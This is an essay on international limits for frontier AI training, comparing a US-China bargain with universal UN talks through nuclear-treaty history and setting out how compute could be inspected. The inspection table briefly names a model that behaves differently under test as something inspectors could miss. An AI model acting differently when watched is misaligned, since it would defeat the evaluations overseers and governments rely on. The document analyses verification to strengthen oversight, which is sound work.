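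In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much stricter draft treaty. The institute is an American group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. The treaty would forbid any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. Owners would have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. The treaty is stricter because Scher and his colleagues wanted to prevent the building of superintelligence, while Altman and his colleagues wanted to supervise it.

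The UN could host either kind of agency if enough states joined a treaty to create it, though its Advisory Body decided in 2024 that an agency was premature. APEC could not host one, since it cannot create legal duties and avoids military questions. The Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, is also not a member of APEC.

APEC's advantage is that Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, is a member. APEC's member economies could voluntarily compare records of chip shipments. But a UN-linked agency might be able to work with Taiwan without APEC. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites there under an arrangement that also involves the United States, even though Taiwan lost its place in the agency in the 1970s.

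### What inspectors could check

Nuclear inspectors look for uranium and plutonium, which are rare and radioactive. AI inspectors would look for large numbers of advanced chips, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, while the finished model is a set of numbers that fits on a few hard drives.

| Object | How inspectors could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
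| Chips | Record each chip at the factory, then visit a random sample of owners | Smuggled chips, chips sold before the register began, secret factories |
| Data centres | Look for buildings, cooling and power supply in satellite images, then visit | What the computers are doing, and work split among small sites |
| Large training runs | Recalculate random parts of a declared run and compare the results | Training on undeclared chips |
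| Test results | Repeat the test on the same model | A model that behaves differently under test, or a substitute model |

Large data centres are the hardest to hide. One with 100,000 H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, enough for a small city. But an inspector who finds one still doesn't know whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

To tell the difference, inspectors would need records from the chips. A company could save copies of its model at intervals during training and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but it will no longer match if the company later alters the copy. The inspectors would then choose a few stretches of the training at random, and a trusted computer would repeat the calculations to check that they lead from one saved copy to the next.

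Random checks can work well on records that look genuine. If a company has falsified 1% of its records and inspectors check 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of finding at least one false record. But these checks won't reveal forbidden training in a building the inspectors don't know about, so inspectors also need chip registers and satellite images.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance even if some of the methods failed. They add that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attempts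 to defeat them. Their analysis covers only projects with thousands of advanced chips.

A limit on very large training runs is the most realistic kind to inspect. Limits on what a model can do are harder to check, because failing to find a dangerous ability in tests doesn't prove the model lacks it. To check limits on how people use AI, inspectors would need access to private conversations and military networks, which few governments would grant.

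### The case for a US-China bargain first

The United States and China own most of the computing power that a limit would restrict. On one view, they must agree on the terms between themselves, and the UN can only bring in other countries afterwards. Two nuclear treaties support this view.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Talks on a complete ban had gone on for years without agreement, partly because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered three. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow, left out underground tests and finished the treaty in less than two weeks. The treaty could do without inspections because each side could detect, from a distance, the kinds of tests it banned. More than a hundred countries signed within months.

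The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 followed a similar course. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids all others from acquiring them. Delegates had discussed the idea for years, but the negotiations made real progress only after the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1967. The Assembly endorsed the treaty ten months later.

On this reading, the UN's AI votes of 2025 put things in the wrong order, because a majority of states adopted a rule for nuclear command systems without the support of any country that has such systems. The American delegate made a broader version of this complaint in the First Committee, saying that "the obstacle to nuclear disarmament today is not a shortage of conferences". In her government's view, the obstacle was that Russia and China refused to engage in meaningful arms control.

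### The case for universal talks first

The same history also supports the opposite order, with the General Assembly acting before the nuclear powers agreed. In November 1962, nine months before the powers signed the partial test ban in Moscow, the Assembly recommended a ban on tests in the same three environments if they could not agree on a complete one. Ireland had been calling for a non-proliferation treaty since 1958, and the Assembly adopted its proposal unanimously in 1961, six years before the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts.

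Countries without nuclear weapons also changed the second treaty by obtaining promises of access to civilian nuclear technology and of negotiations on disarmament. Without those promises, fewer of them would have joined. Talks open to all countries can therefore supply wording, make a refusal embarrassing, and show the two powers what others will want in return for signing.

Norms on AI might grow in the same way. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin find in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that international efforts grew in breadth and depth in 2025, when the Secretary-General published the UN's first report on military AI. But the United States changed its vote from yes to no that same year. More discussion did not put more pressure, or at least not enough, on the US government, which mattered most.

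Voters in many countries also demanded an end to nuclear tests because radioactive fallout had turned up in milk and children's teeth. AI lacks this source of pressure. The AI breaches of 2026 alarmed governments but had not yet caused harm that ordinary people could see in their daily lives. A serious accident could change this, and a text that diplomats had already prepared would then be useful to governments.

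### Vetoes, chips and cheating

The veto is a problem for both approaches because the United States and China can each block a limit in the Security Council. Both must therefore consent, whatever the order of the talks. They would also need to protect the limit against later vetoes. Russia had voted for UN sanctions on North Korea, but in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them, and the panel shut down. An AI treaty would be safer with penalties that members could apply without the Council, such as cutting off a violator's supply of chips.

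That would be awkward for China, which has spent years protesting against American chip controls. In one possible bargain, Washington would sell China more chips if inspectors could see how they are used. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered civilian technology to countries that accepted inspections. MacCarthy and Schonander reject any deal that trades powerful chips for Chinese limits on open models, because they oppose negotiating at all. Universal talks would make such an exchange more likely to come up, since many developing countries also want chips. But those talks might also drive Washington away, because most participants would criticize its chip controls.

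Both leaders would be tempted to cheat, since a secret project could give either a decisive advantage. A direct bargain lets them choose a limit that their intelligence agencies can already monitor, as American and Soviet leaders did in the 1963 test ban treaty. They could start by limiting only the largest data centres. An international agency could do more, because Chinese officials would probably rather admit a Brazilian or Swiss inspector than an American one. But inspectors can miss violations. The IAEA had inspected Iraq for years before it discovered, after the 1991 Gulf War, that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at sites the agency had already inspected. Governments then gave the agency wider rights of access, though only in countries that accepted them.

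### Open models and third countries

A limit on training would have to apply before a company publishes a model, because afterwards anyone can copy it. Most of the strongest open models come from China, so a US-China agreement could cover most of them before release. But Beijing promotes open models as its gift to the developing world and is unlikely to restrict them just to please Washington. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see American pressure to do so as an attack on its competitiveness. They also point out that Washington itself encourages open models.

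The universal approach has more to offer here. If developing countries asked for safeguards on the open models they use, China would find it harder to dismiss the request as an American trick, but so far these countries have mostly asked for access. Neither approach can control models already on millions of computers, and people can adapt these models with far fewer chips than any inspector would track.

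Other countries could also undermine a bargain by hosting forbidden projects. Companies already rent computing power across borders, and Gulf states are building very large data centres. France and China refused to sign the test ban, and China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in 1964. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. The United States and China would at first have more leverage over AI, because few countries can obtain enough chips without American technology or Chinese suppliers.

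The resentment can last for generations. The nuclear powers promised in 1968 to negotiate on disarmament, and other members still accuse them of breaking that promise. The treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus. That October, when the First Committee called on the nuclear powers to meet their obligations, China and Russia voted against the resolution and the United States abstained, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Countries without frontier AI know this history and would want their benefits written into an AI treaty from the start.

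On most of these tests, the United States and China have to reach a bargain before a limit can restrain anyone, because they hold the chips, the models and the vetoes. UN talks do not need to wait for that bargain, since drafts and verification methods take years to prepare. In 1963 the three powers could finish quickly because others had prepared so much. The UN risks drafting something neither country could accept, as it did on nuclear command, but its members could reduce that risk by starting with narrower wording that both countries have already used.

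### The case against any binding limit

Some critics would oppose a binding limit even if inspectors could verify it perfectly. They argue that nobody knows enough to write a good one. A cap on computing power that looks sensible one year may look pointless or far too strict three years later, and treaties are slow to amend. A cap could also delay useful medicines or software that repairs security flaws. Governments could address part of this by letting a technical committee revise the cap, but its decisions would involve hundreds of billions of dollars, and every company and government affected would lobby it.

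Another fear is that an agency able to monitor every large computer in the world would know a great deal about companies and armies, and that a government in control of it could cripple its rivals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues favour research on verification but also want safeguards against such abuse. Others expect the limit to constrain American companies more than a Chinese state project, because the companies would face leaks, lawsuits and a free press if they cheated, while the state project might not.

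MacCarthy and Schonander reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning. They want the US-China talks to produce only what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" discussions and actions, not a binding treaty or even shared norms. They would keep any later global body strictly non-regulatory. This approach avoids the veto and needs no inspectors, and it suits dangers that each government already wants to prevent at home, such as criminals using AI to attack hospitals.

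It does much less about racing. If both governments believe that the next model may be dangerous but also that the other will build it first, each can sensibly decide on its own to go ahead. A binding limit would then be worth its drawbacks, provided that each side could catch the other cheating in time to respond. In late 2026 the methods for doing so were still largely theoretical.

The objections are weaker against narrow bans than against caps on all large training runs. Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which would place almost no burden on honest companies. The ban would also add little for most governments, since the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids them to develop such weapons with any tool, but the convention has no way to verify compliance.
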